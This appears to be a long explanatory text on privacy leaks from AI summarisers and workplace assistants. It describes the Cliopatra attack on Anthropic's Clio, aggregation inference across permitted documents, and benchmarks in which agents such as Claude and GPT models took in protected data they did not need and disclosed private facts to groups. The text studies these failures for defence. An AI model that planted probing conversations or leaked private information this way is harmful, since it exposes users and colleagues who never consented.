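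The 96% figure is the share of groups affected. Only 51 of 1,835 planted strings leaked, since each summary quoted just a few conversations. Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and ran a filter over the summaries. Together, these measures cut the leaks to zero and the number of published groups from 54 to 32. He didn't test them separately, and some of the filter's patterns were written to match the planted strings, an advantage a real filter wouldn't have. The test also counted only exact matches, so it would have missed a summary that described somebody as the developer who wrote about a start-up on 15 January.

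### Clio and the attack on it

Anthropic, which makes Claude, built a system that lets analysts study what people use Claude for without reading their conversations. The system, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), tries to avoid both quoting and paraphrasing private details. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. Software groups similar answers, and a model writes a title and a short description for each group. Analysts see only these titles and descriptions.

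Clio has four layers of protection:

- The model that reads each conversation has instructions to leave out private information.
- The system discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
- The model that describes each group gets the same instructions about private information.
- Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that no single layer is perfect, but they expected the layers to be strong in combination. When they tested the combination on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Anthropic tells users that it has tested extensively to confirm this.

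*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested the layers against a deliberate attacker. The attacker is an outsider who already knows a little about the target, reads the published descriptions, and can add conversations to the system by using the chatbot. Dana asks ordinary questions rather than planting content, but the experiment also tested whether instructions to leave out private details work, and any company that offers summaries of sensitive text may depend on such instructions.

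The researchers ran a local copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed 100 invented medical chats into 1,000 real conversations from a public collection. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn their disease. In the most vulnerable set-up, the attacker extracted the disease from up to 65% of the targets' chats with nearly 100% precision.

That set-up ran Clio with Qwen models, but Anthropic hadn't designed Clio's instructions for them. With Claude models, the attacker answered for 17% of the chats, was right every time, and could be sure of every answer. A model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right for 22% of all the chats, but there was no way to tell which of its guesses were right.

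The attack also weakened as the collection grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms and Clio ran on Claude models, the share of exposed chats fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's own studies use even larger collections. A company that ran such a system on its employees' chats might have only a few thousand conversations, and colleagues tend to know one another's ages and sometimes their symptoms.

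The most useful results for such a company concern the first and last layers. Before any attack, Annamalai and colleagues checked what the first model had kept from the 100 medical chats. Claude Haiku 3, which the original Clio also used, had left the disease in 49 of its short descriptions and the person's gender in 53. A newer model might do better. In the last layer, the checking model flagged none of the 163 group descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease. It gave more than half of them the top score for privacy, on the grounds that they contained no names and the symptoms were generic. Redaction software that looks only for listed identifiers makes much the same mistake.

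### Anthropic's answer and the outside audit

When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic replied promptly. It questioned how feasible the attack was but accepted that attacks of this kind pose a risk. The measures it said it was exploring included better filtering of sensitive content in the description of each conversation and the summary of each group, and limits on who can use the system.

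By August, Anthropic had renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and opened it to a few outside research groups. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups each asked their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only the grouped results, which Anthropic also published.

Anthropic commissioned an audit of those results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users and found none. The team did link one group to a popular open-source project, because the description kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially.

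Anthropic also says it isn't very worried about planted conversations. It announces a sample's dates only after a study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant them or what the researchers were asking. The conversations would then have to be picked in the random sampling, end up in the right group and get past both automatic and human review. Anthropic calls this possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward.

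Annamalai and colleagues don't think the audit or this argument rules out their attack. The outside researchers would know the study's questions in advance, and they or people they know could plant conversations. Anthropic considered outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who design a malicious study, but not a researcher who plants conversations. Annamalai and colleagues also reply that criminals reportedly do plant conversations on a large scale, and that an audit is more informative if it assumes a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

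The two results are compatible. The Imperial team examined finished descriptions from three real studies and failed to identify anyone, which is good evidence that those releases were safe to publish. The team had no opportunity to plant anything, so the audit can't show how well the system would resist someone who did.

Anthropic's appendix also shows how readers can recover a hidden figure by subtraction. Suppose a study reports that 70% of a group of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% medium, and omits the remaining category because it is too small. Readers can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person, which is reasonable when the conversations come from strangers all over the world. But in a survey of Dana's department, colleagues might easily guess who the one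 very frustrated person is.

### A limit on what all the answers reveal

Differential privacy, which Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what a reader can learn about any one record from all the answers together. Dwork, in *A Firm Foundation For Private Data Analysis*, explains that it addresses a difficulty that remains even if an organisation has solved every problem of access control. The definition compares two collections, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A procedure *M*, which includes some randomness, turns a collection into published results. It is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results *E*,

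Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

This means that adding or removing one record can hardly change the chance of any result. ε (epsilon) limits how much the chance can change, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, often zero or close to it. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague's record is in the collection. If δ is zero and ε is 1, no result can raise that probability above 73%. If ε is 0.04 instead, the limit is 51%.

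When the same data produce several answers, the values of ε add up, so people call the total a privacy budget. Ten answers at 0.1 each use as much of it as one answer at 1. When the budget is gone, the system has to stop giving new answers about those data, though it can repeat old ones, which uses no budget. Because colleagues can combine the answers they get, the whole company would have to share one budget.

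Suppose the company in Dana's pay survey caps every salary in the calculation at 100,000, so one person can change a total by at most that much. A standard method adds random noise to each total, with an average size of 100,000 / ε. With ε at 1, the average for all 400 staff would typically be off by about 250, which hardly matters. The average for Dana's ten colleagues would be off by about 10,000, which would make it nearly useless. If Dana subtracted April's total from March's to find the leaver's 70,000, her answer would typically be off by about 150,000. She could gradually remove the noise by repeating the same questions and averaging the answers, but each repeat would use more of the budget.

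*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, applies this idea to chatbot conversations. Its system does much the same job as Clio but with a formal guarantee. It adds noise when it groups the conversations and when it counts each group's members. For a sample of conversations in each group, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. A model then writes the group's summary from the most common keywords alone, without seeing any conversation, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model following instructions to leave out private details.

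Privacy protection can make rarer subjects disappear from the summaries. With a large privacy budget, URANIA covered about 72% of the topics that a version without privacy protection found. When Liu and colleagues cut the budget for grouping from 10 to 2 and the one for keywords from 5 to 1, coverage fell to about 8%, and the number of groups fell from roughly 3,700 to 300. A model that compared individual summaries still rated URANIA's better in 62% to 70% of cases, but summaries from both versions scored below 1.4 on a separate five-point scale.

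A larger collection can use a smaller budget because the noise matters less in large counts. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used URANIA to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images, with ε at 0.04 or less for all the published statistics together. They could report which uses were common, but the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used. The guarantee covers single conversations, so someone who had ten about the same illness would get weaker protection, with ε effectively ten times as large.

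Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on URANIA. With ε at 25, the attacker answered correctly 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε at 50, the attacker was correct 58% to 100% of the time. Both values of ε are so large that the formal guarantee is almost meaningless (e²⁵ is about 72 billion), and the researchers chose them mainly for comparison with Clio's checking model. Kairouz, who works at Google, helped write both papers, so he had some stake in URANIA doing well. But URANIA's advantage at 25 is plausible, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary, and the attacker couldn't tell which diseases were real.

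### Why one document is different

Differential privacy suits averages and themes because they should stay about the same when one person's data is removed. But a summary of the consultant's report should depend almost entirely on that report. If the report is the record that needs protection, differential privacy requires that the same summary be about as likely to appear if the report didn't exist. A summary that met this condition with a small ε would tell Dana practically nothing about the factories.

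The directors could try to protect each sentence instead of the whole report. That might work for a minor detail, but the most important finding may be in a single sentence, such as a recommendation to close a plant. A faithful summary has to include that finding, but protecting the sentence requires a summary that would read much the same if the sentence were removed from the report.

For a single document, the old method is still the safest. The directors can decide what staff may know, write it on one page, and give the assistant that page instead of the report. Dana can then ask as many questions as she likes, because the assistant has only that page to draw on.

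## Documents that are harmless alone and sensitive together

Dana is planning a trip to her company's site in Northfield and asks the assistant if there is anything she should know before she books it. The assistant finds three notices. The property manager is giving up the lease, the head of recruitment has frozen hiring at the site, and the travel desk has booked six people from human resources into a nearby hotel for the same week in May. The assistant lists all three and adds that the site may be about to close.

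The assistant never opened the directors' closure plan. None of the notices mentions a closure, so there was no sentence for anyone to redact.

### Aggregation and inference

Aggregation means combining items that are each permitted but together reveal something sensitive. Researchers worked on it in the 1980s and 1990s, when the US government wanted databases that could hold information at several levels of secrecy and show each user only the permitted levels. *NCSC Technical Report* (Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues), a 1996 survey of this work for the US National Computer Security Center, treats aggregation and inference as related but different problems.

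In an inference problem, people can work out a protected fact from facts they are allowed to see. In an aggregation problem, an organisation considers a collection more secret than any single item in it. Dana's company has an inference problem, because Dana can work out the closure plan, which the directors protected. By the survey's strict definition, it would have an aggregation problem only if somebody had decided that the three notices need more protection together than separately. Tallam calls it "aggregation inference" when an assistant combines permitted documents into a revealing answer, which describes Dana's case well.

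A collection can be sensitive because it links different pieces of information. In an example from Ashby and colleagues, an employee's name and a salary figure are each harmless, but the fact that this employee earns that salary is sensitive. A collection can also be sensitive because of its size. *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) notes that releasing a small part of a database may be safe when releasing a large part is not. For instance, an outsider learns very little about a company from one phone number, but can see how it is organised from the whole directory.

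Database designers could protect links between data fairly well. For example, they could store names and salaries in separate tables and restrict access to the table that connected them. The survey described effective protection as still a research issue for collections that become sensitive because of their size.

Restricting a table wouldn't hide the closure, because no table connects Dana's three notices. A reader connects them by knowing why companies leave buildings. Many early researchers assumed that people would reason only from what was in the database, but Ashby and colleagues objected that real users also have common knowledge and common sense. A language model can now supply much of that knowledge and common sense.

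Some invented numbers show how three weak clues can become a strong one. Suppose that 1% of the company's sites close in a given year, so the odds of a closure are 1 to 99. Every closing site has all three notices. Among the sites that stay open, 1 in 10 gives up a lease, perhaps to move across the road, 1 in 5 freezes hiring, and 1 in 10 gets a group visit from human resources. The notices therefore multiply the odds by 10, 5 and 10:

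(1/99) × 10 × 5 × 10 = 500/99

That is a probability of about 83%. The lease notice alone would have raised it to only 9%, and the hiring freeze alone to 5%. (As with the clues in the complaint report, multiplying works only if the events are independent. If an ordinary reorganisation often produces all three, the notices reveal less.)

Under one definition in the survey, information leaks when the probability of an unauthorised conclusion rises above an acceptable limit. If the directors set that limit at 50%, each notice passes by itself but the three together fail, so anyone who checks them one at a time will approve them all.

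### The missing place in the access list

Tallam states the problem as a question about a function. Suppose a person may read the documents *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, and an assistant combines them into a result:

*r* = *f*(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ)

May that person have *r*?

An access list can't record the answer. Each list belongs to one document, and *r* has no owner or list because it doesn't exist until the assistant writes it. An administrator could try to write down the forbidden combinations in advance, but 200,000 files can form about 1.3 quadrillion sets of three. Even a complete list of combinations would be too crude, because the answer also depends on *f*. If Dana asks which hotels near Northfield are full in May, the assistant might use all three notices without revealing anything about the closure.

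For an assistant, *f* is a neural network, and Tallam points out that nobody has formally specified its behaviour. People may also not know in advance which documents the assistant will use, since it can find new ones as it works. The person who gets the answer may never learn which documents contributed to it.

More flexible permissions have the same limitation. Attribute-based rules still apply to each document separately. Relationship-based access control grants access through recorded connections, such as Dana's membership of the team that owns a folder. Tallam considers it the closest existing model to what AI agents need, but it can't link separate accesses to limit what someone may combine from them.

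The problem gets harder when several agents share a task. One might retrieve the lease notice and another the hiring freeze, while a third writes the answer. Tallam uses "authorization propagation" to mean keeping permissions intact along such a chain. This includes deciding how much authority one agent may pass to the next, and when to check permissions that could change before the work is finished.

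Tallam calls aggregation "genuinely unsolved in the general case" but thinks organisations can still limit it by recording which documents contributed to an answer, forbidding particular combinations, and tracking how each result depends on earlier steps. Tallam reports that one system that tracks these dependencies raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. But somebody has to write the policies first, and Dana's company has none about combining leases with hotel bookings.

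### The American rule on compilations

The US government does have a rule for combinations. *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), also known as Executive Order 13526, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that:

- meets the order's usual standards for classification, and
- is not otherwise revealed in the individual items.

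Under the usual standards, information can be classified only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans or intelligence sources. An official with the authority to classify it must expect disclosure to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. If the need to classify it is in significant doubt, the official must leave it unclassified.

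A company can't classify anything in this sense, but the same reasoning applies to Dana's notices. The directors think the closure needs protection, since they put the plan in a restricted folder. They could also describe the damage: skilled staff might leave early, and customers might look for other suppliers. None of the notices reveals the closure by itself. If the lease notice had included the words "as we are leaving Northfield", the company could have just restricted that notice. Instead, the rule would protect the combination and leave each notice with its existing audience.

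The difficulty is getting somebody to apply the rule. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2010) sets out how agencies must carry out the order. If existing guidance classifies a combination, an employee can follow it. If the combination reveals something new, it has to go to an official with the authority to classify it. Under the order, employees who lack that authority but produce something they think needs classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

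All of this depends on a person noticing the combination. The property manager knows about the lease but has no reason to look at hotel bookings, and the travel desk doesn't follow recruitment. Dana's assistant puts the three notices together in seconds. So the first person who could report the combination to the directors is Dana, one of the people they wanted to keep it from.

Labels don't solve this. Obama's order requires people who combine classified sources to carry the markings over to the new document, and Copilot does much the same with labels. But if all three notices are labeled "General", a file that Copilot generates from them will be too.

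The Pentagon was already discussing this problem in early 2024. Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led its generative AI task force, said he could theorise "pretty confidently" that unclassified data could add up to something classified, because this had happened even before generative AI. DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models* reports that he was concerned about how fast the models worked and how much information they could reach. He mentioned maintenance manuals, and scattered details that together show where a unit will be and when. He also wondered whether anyone could trust that a secret a model seemed to reveal was real. His team was then working on a classification guide for language models.

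The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (March 2026) prohibits agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control. The ban also covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. For other systems, the notice advises agencies to involve their security and technology staff in decisions. It also advises them to update their policies.

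The ban on entering classified information includes no rule for compilation. An employee who enters three unclassified documents doesn't break the ban, even if the answer combines them into something an official would classify. The secret then first appears in the output, on a system that may not be approved to hold it.

### Twenty-five years of weapons tests

The compilation rule lets officials protect a combination of documents without restricting each one. In July 2026, the Pentagon instead restricted the individual documents when its office for operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view. Congress created the office in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work.

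The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI and other tools to combine scattered details from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American infrastructure and defences. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, an unnamed official said the office had moved the reports to a secure network for authorised personnel. Readers now need a Common Access Card to open them, which the Pentagon issues to certain military, government and contractor staff.

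Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (2026) objected in a letter to the Defense Secretary, pointing out that the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls". They said the Pentagon appeared to be avoiding disclosure of information the public needs to judge whether expensive weapons are safe and effective, and they asked what analysis had led to the decision.

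The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, cited another statute, which requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website. The group couldn't see how wanting better operational security could override these laws.

Critics had other reasons to doubt the Pentagon's explanation. In 2025, the department cut the office's authorised civilian staff from 126 to 30. A policy analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense called it "suspicious" that this came before a request for much higher military spending, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Pentagon had also kept the reports off its public website after the attacks of September 2001, though the public could still get printed copies. Tom Christie, who ran the office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that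 the thinking had been "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He wanted the reports back online, since the law already allowed the office to put sensitive details in a classified version.

The new restriction was also an odd way to stop adversaries that use AI, because the reports had been public for years. POGO found on 17 August that the office had removed only the links to the files, which were still on the Pentagon's website. POGO then compiled a public archive of the reports. Removing the links had much the same effect as hiding a SharePoint site from search while leaving its files open to anyone with a link. That might deter a casual reader, but a foreign intelligence service probably already has copies. Withholding future reports would achieve more, but the official didn't say whether the Pentagon planned to.

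The classification rules include a test for recovering information that is already public. Before an agency reclassifies information it has declassified and released online, the Information Security Oversight Office requires it to consider how often people accessed the information and whether anyone has copied or publicised it. The test doesn't strictly apply to these reports, which were never classified, but they would almost certainly fail it.

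### Mosaic theory and the argument about AI

The Pentagon's explanation is a form of mosaic theory, which American agencies have long used to refuse requests for documents. An agency withholds information that is harmless alone because an adversary might combine it with other information to learn something sensitive.

In a 2005 Yale Law Journal article, the legal scholar David Pozen accepted that this theory was basically valid but argued that agencies had applied it in ways that nobody could disprove and that invited abuse. Almost any document might reveal something sensitive when combined with others, so the theory can justify withholding almost anything. Agencies had used it more aggressively since September 2001, and Pozen wanted judges to examine their claims more closely.

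The same reasoning could lead a company to restrict so many documents that work stalls. To hide the closure, Dana's employer might restrict the documents about the lease, the hiring freeze and the hotel booking. But a cancelled cleaning contract could also be a clue, and so could an unusually small order for printer paper. If the company restricted those records too, employees would soon be asking for permission to read routine notices they needed for their work.

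Adam Klein, a former chair of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, thinks AI makes the danger more concrete. In *AI and Declassification* (Klein, 2024), he suggests that a model could detect patterns that people miss, such as adjectives that tend to appear in documents about one technology. A foreign agency also has a limited number of analysts who know the United States well, and a model could help them review far more documents. Even if most of the model's guesses were wrong, the exercise would still be worthwhile, because the analysts could discard the bad ones. Klein was writing mainly about redacted intelligence documents, and he didn't test how well a model would do.

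Klein takes the risk seriously, but he calls dramatically reducing transparency a "deeply misguided" response because it would damage public trust. He recommends that agencies test documents before release by having a model try to work out secrets from them.

Such tests would partly answer Pozen's objection. The Pentagon could have a model compile a vulnerability profile from the weapons reports, then check whether it contains anything damaging that no single report reveals. Much of the profile might only repeat defects that the reports describe openly. A harmless result wouldn't prove that the reports are safe together, since an adversary might have other documents or a better model, and Klein expects such simulations to give only limited assurance. But a damaging result would be evidence of the risk, and the Pentagon could show it to Congress in private. Without that evidence, its case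 for restricting these reports is weak, especially when anyone can still get copies.

### What web searches reveal together

Experimental evidence suggests that harmless-looking steps can add up to a breach. Tallam cites an April 2026 study in which an attack that split requests into harmless-looking subtasks succeeded 71% of the time across 14 enterprise scenarios.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents reveal private information through their web searches. A research agent may read a company's documents and then search the web for related facts. Anyone who can see those searches, including the search provider, might be able to work out what the documents said.

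The researchers wrote 1,001 tasks, each a chain of questions in which one answer becomes part of the next question. Most chains alternate between company documents and the web. In one example, an agent looks for the 2020 growth in online traffic at Lee's Market, an invented company. It searches the web twice before it finds the answer, 15%, in a private document. The next question requires a web search that includes "15%". No single search reveals that the company's online traffic grew by 15%, but someone who sees all three can make a good guess.

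Another language model played the observer. It saw only the web searches, in order, and tried to answer private questions about the company or make true statements about it. The researchers counted a task as leaking if at least one of these attempts was fully or partly correct. They then trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways:

| Version of the model | Tasks solved completely | Tasks that leaked |
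|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve the tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve them without leaking | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training the model only to succeed at its tasks made the leaks worse, partly because it searched the web more often (7.4 times per task, up from 3.8). The version trained for privacy still made 5.1 searches per task but included less information in them, naming the company in 16.8% of its searches, compared with 42.9% for the original model.

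Instructions alone were less effective. When the researchers warned the original model about leaks, it still leaked in 25.5% of tasks. Across six open models, the warning's effect ranged from a large improvement to almost none.

The leak rate also depended on the observer. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the observer, the rates on 100 test tasks were 52.0% for the original model, 75.7% for the version trained only to succeed and 14.3% for the version trained for privacy. Opus also graded the guesses, so some of the increase may come from more lenient grading.

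Gurung and colleagues describe their set-up as a stress test. The observer saw every search for a task, without other users' searches mixed in. The researchers designed the tasks to encourage leaks and used only three invented companies. The headline rates also include leaks from individual careless searches, so they don't measure aggregation alone. The large differences between the training methods are more informative than the exact rates.

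Dana's assistant could leak the closure in the same way. Suppose she asks what would happen to the Northfield staff if the site closed, and the assistant searches the web for redundancy pay, the cost of ending a commercial lease in Northfield, and other large employers in the town. The search provider could then reach the same conclusion as Dana without seeing any of the notices.

The company could filter names out of its assistant's web searches. When the researchers did this with the model they had trained for privacy, the share of tasks with leaks fell to 1.1%, and the model still solved 52.6% of all tasks. But if the filter removed "Northfield", Dana's assistant would have trouble finding other employers there.

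## Need-to-know when the assistant reads first

Dana had permission to open all three Northfield notices, but she was only booking a trip. It helped her to know that the company was giving up the building, but she had no use for the notice about the hiring freeze. Under need-to-know, her assistant should have left that notice out.

### Rules that depend on a purpose

President Obama's executive order on classified information allows access only to people whom an agency has found eligible, who have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and who need to know the information. It defines need-to-know as a determination that someone "requires access to specific classified information" to perform or assist in a lawful and authorised government function. A Top Secret clearance therefore doesn't entitle anyone to every Top Secret file. Agencies must also update their routine distribution lists at least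 once a year, because people's jobs and needs change.

Similarly, the HIPAA Privacy Rule in the United States requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit its use and disclosure of patient information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. A billing clerk may need the date and type of a treatment but not the psychiatrist's notes. This limit doesn't apply when a doctor asks another provider for records to treat a patient.

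Banks and law firms use information barriers, which Microsoft describes as policies that restrict or prevent communication between groups. A bank separates the staff who advise on a takeover from those who trade the companies' shares. If a law firm hires a lawyer who used to act for the other side in a case, it may shut them out of that case. The Chinese Wall policy is a stricter version that depends on what each person has already read.

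All three rules depend on what somebody will do with the information, which an access list doesn't record. The list can show that the billing clerk may open a patient's record, but not whether she is preparing an invoice or looking up her neighbour's diagnosis. The hospital has relied on her knowing the difference and worrying about getting caught.

An assistant usually receives a question without a stated purpose, so it has to guess how much information the task requires. Using an assistant also makes it harder to say whose need counts, whether the assistant's own reading is a form of access, and who will receive the answer.

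### Whose need counts

Suppose human resources builds an agent that answers questions about parental leave. It runs under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, and that account can open every employee's leave file. When an employee named Dana asks why leave requests take so long, the agent reads a colleague's file and tells her that a custody dispute delayed his request.

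The person who built the agent may have needed those files to test it, and the service account needs them for only some questions. Dana doesn't need them, and her need is the one that should count because she is the one who learns about the dispute.

Computer scientists call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own wider authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run, had permission to write usage statistics in a directory that also held billing records. A user who couldn't change the billing file directly told the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

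Copilot mostly avoids this problem by searching with Dana's permissions instead of its own. But many agents have their own accounts or act with delegated permissions, as the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) points out. Microsoft says that Purview, its compliance software, treats agents' accounts much like those of human users. That makes sense for record-keeping, but it doesn't settle need-to-know, because an employee's tasks stay fairly stable while an agent's can change with every question. In a training course for administrators, Microsoft also warns that some agents differ from users in ways that "silently break existing policies".

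### Whether the assistant's reading counts

One can argue that software reading a file gives nobody access to it. Search engines have indexed confidential files for decades without anyone calling it a breach. Obama's order also applies the three conditions to persons, and an assistant can't sign a nondisclosure agreement. It requires agencies to make sure their computer systems keep unauthorised people out, but it doesn't treat the systems as recipients.

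But the order defines access as "the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information, so a person can have access before learning anything. If an assistant has read a file and would disclose it in reply to one more question, the user has that opportunity. The assistant's reading therefore matters to the extent that someone could get the information from the assistant.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that measures both what agents take in and what they will disclose afterwards. The researchers gave ten agents 1,182 routine tasks from 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and law, with no attacker involved. Before the tests, they listed the minimum information for each task, including an item only if an agent couldn't complete the task correctly without it.

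In one task, a user asks for a patient's fasting glucose and HbA1c, a longer-term measure of blood sugar. The agent can request only those two fields, but nothing stops it from requesting the whole record, which also contains the patient's national identity number and home address. After each task, the researchers switched off the agent's tools and asked it a follow-up question about the protected information.

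| Agent | Completed the task | Took in protected information it didn't need | Disclosed protected information when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |

These four include the highest and lowest rates among the ten agents. Agents that completed more tasks generally took in more unneeded information, though GPT-5.1 was both capable and fairly restrained. The last column includes some cases in which the agent disclosed information it had not visibly taken in, perhaps by guessing or by inferring it from permitted material. Claude Sonnet 4 both took in and disclosed unneeded information in 45.6% of cases.

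Checking only the agents' answers would have missed much of this. In nearly two-thirds of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4 read protected information it didn't need, its answer to the original task disclosed none of it. The doctor would have seen two correct blood-sugar values and no sign that the agent had also read the patient's home address.

The standard is strict because it excludes anything useful only for context or for checking an answer. A careful human assistant might well open a second file to confirm a figure. The newest models tested are also about a year old. But Zhang and colleagues designed every task so that the agents could complete it without taking in more than the minimum.

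Telling the agents never to expose listed categories of personal data without authorisation reduced the share of cases with unneeded information from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1. Permission filtering wouldn't have helped if the person asking had the right to open the whole record, as a doctor normally would.

### The same fact in two flows

Need-to-know depends on the recipient's task. In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a broader test called contextual integrity, based on whether each flow of information follows the norms of its setting. The relevant factors are the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the conditions under which it was shared.

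Suppose Dana tells her manager that she is having back surgery in May, so he can find someone else to visit Northfield. A week later, somebody in the project's group chat asks who can go, and the manager's assistant replies on his behalf that Dana can't because of her surgery.

| | Dana tells her manager | The assistant tells the group |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Dana | The manager's assistant |
| Recipient | Her manager | Fourteen colleagues |
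| Subject | Dana | Dana |
| Type | Health | Health |
| Conditions | In confidence, to rearrange a trip | None that Dana agreed to |

This fact was appropriate to share with Dana's manager but not with the group. The assistant could have said only that Dana isn't available in May, which is all the group needed. An access list wouldn't have caught the mistake, because the manager was allowed to read Dana's message and his assistant was acting for him.

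*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026) tested almost this situation with 562 artificial workplace conversations. In each, a model spoke for one member of a team of twenty and had notes from that person's earlier talks with individual colleagues. The notes mixed private facts, such as an illness, with practical constraints, such as a wish to avoid extra work. A good answer used the constraint without revealing the reason for it.

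In one comparison, the researchers told the models who should not receive the private information. GPT-5.5 still leaked it in 14.2% of one-to-one conversations and 26.7% of group conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 9.9% to 23.5%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was the only one of the seven models that leaked slightly less in groups.

Without that warning, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of the group conversations and Gemini in 39.1%. Ruzzetti and colleagues counted every disclosure as a leak because the notes didn't say what the person was willing to share, though some real employees would mind the disclosures less. The strictest privacy instructions cut both rates to about 9% but also made the models less helpful. The share of GPT-5.5's answers that used the person's constraints or preferences fell from 82.0% to 65.8%.

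Many of the stronger models' leaks seem to happen even though the models understand the situation. In separate tests on the same conversations, the models could often identify who was present, who already knew the secret and whether the group should hear it, but they still disclosed it when they had a question to answer. Longer conversations may make this worse, since *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that privacy can deteriorate over successive rounds even when a model handles a single access decision well.

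### Answers that a whole channel can read

Microsoft's Channel Agent checks only the permissions of the person asking. When Dana asks it a question in a Teams channel, its reply can therefore show thirteen colleagues information that Dana is allowed to see but they are not. This is a less familiar form of the confused deputy problem.

According to Microsoft, if other members may lack access to a file, the agent lets Dana review the answer and choose whether to share it. She knows her colleagues and may spot an obviously private detail. But she probably can't see thirteen people's permissions, and she has just asked a question in front of them, so she is likely to press "share".

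In many channels this won't matter much, because the agent uses files from the channel's own SharePoint site, which most members can usually open. Meetings are a bigger problem. If someone adds the agent to a meeting, it writes a summary from the transcript, and people have 24 hours to approve or reject it. If nobody acts, the agent adds the summary to its knowledge and can then use it to answer any channel member, including people who weren't at the meeting and can't open the transcript.

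The agent doesn't support information barriers either. Microsoft doesn't describe how information would cross one, but suppose a bank's compliance officer, who belongs to the traders' channel, takes the channel's agent into a meeting with the merger team. Nobody rejects the summary, and the next day a trader asks the agent what is new. According to Microsoft, Teams checks barrier policies when somebody joins a team, and the new member can then use all the team's functions "without further checks". A check on joining would not stop an agent from carrying information between people who aren't allowed to be in the same team.

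Channel Agent was still in public preview in July, according to Microsoft's *How Channel Agent works*. A bank should block it for now. Microsoft's set-up guide says the agent won't use files if a DLP policy prevents AI use, but the company's compliance guidance contradicts this. An administrator who depends on such a policy should test that policy.

A stricter rule would let an answer use only what its whole audience may read. If *A* is the audience and *D*(*a*) is the set of documents that person *a* may open, the assistant may draw on

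⋂ *D*(*a*), for every *a* in *A*

which means the documents that appear in everyone's set. Bhatt and colleagues' proposal for participant-aware access control follows the same principle.

The rule can make an assistant much less useful in a large group. If thirteen members can open 10,000 files and a contractor can open only 200 of them, the assistant can use only those 200 for everybody. It may also have to refuse to tell Dana something in the group that it would tell her in private. The audience can also change after the assistant answers, such as when a new member scrolls back through old answers.

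Glean, which sells workplace search, uses an even simpler rule for public replies in the chat program Slack. According to Glean's *Manage permissions and security*, these replies draw only on material that is public or that anyone in the organisation can find through Glean. An employee who wants more can request a private answer that includes restricted sources. Slack likewise offers automatic summaries only for files everyone can access. Glean's rule excludes some files that a small team could properly discuss, but it doesn't depend on who is in the channel, so it still works when another employee joins. Glean doesn't respond at all in channels with outsiders.

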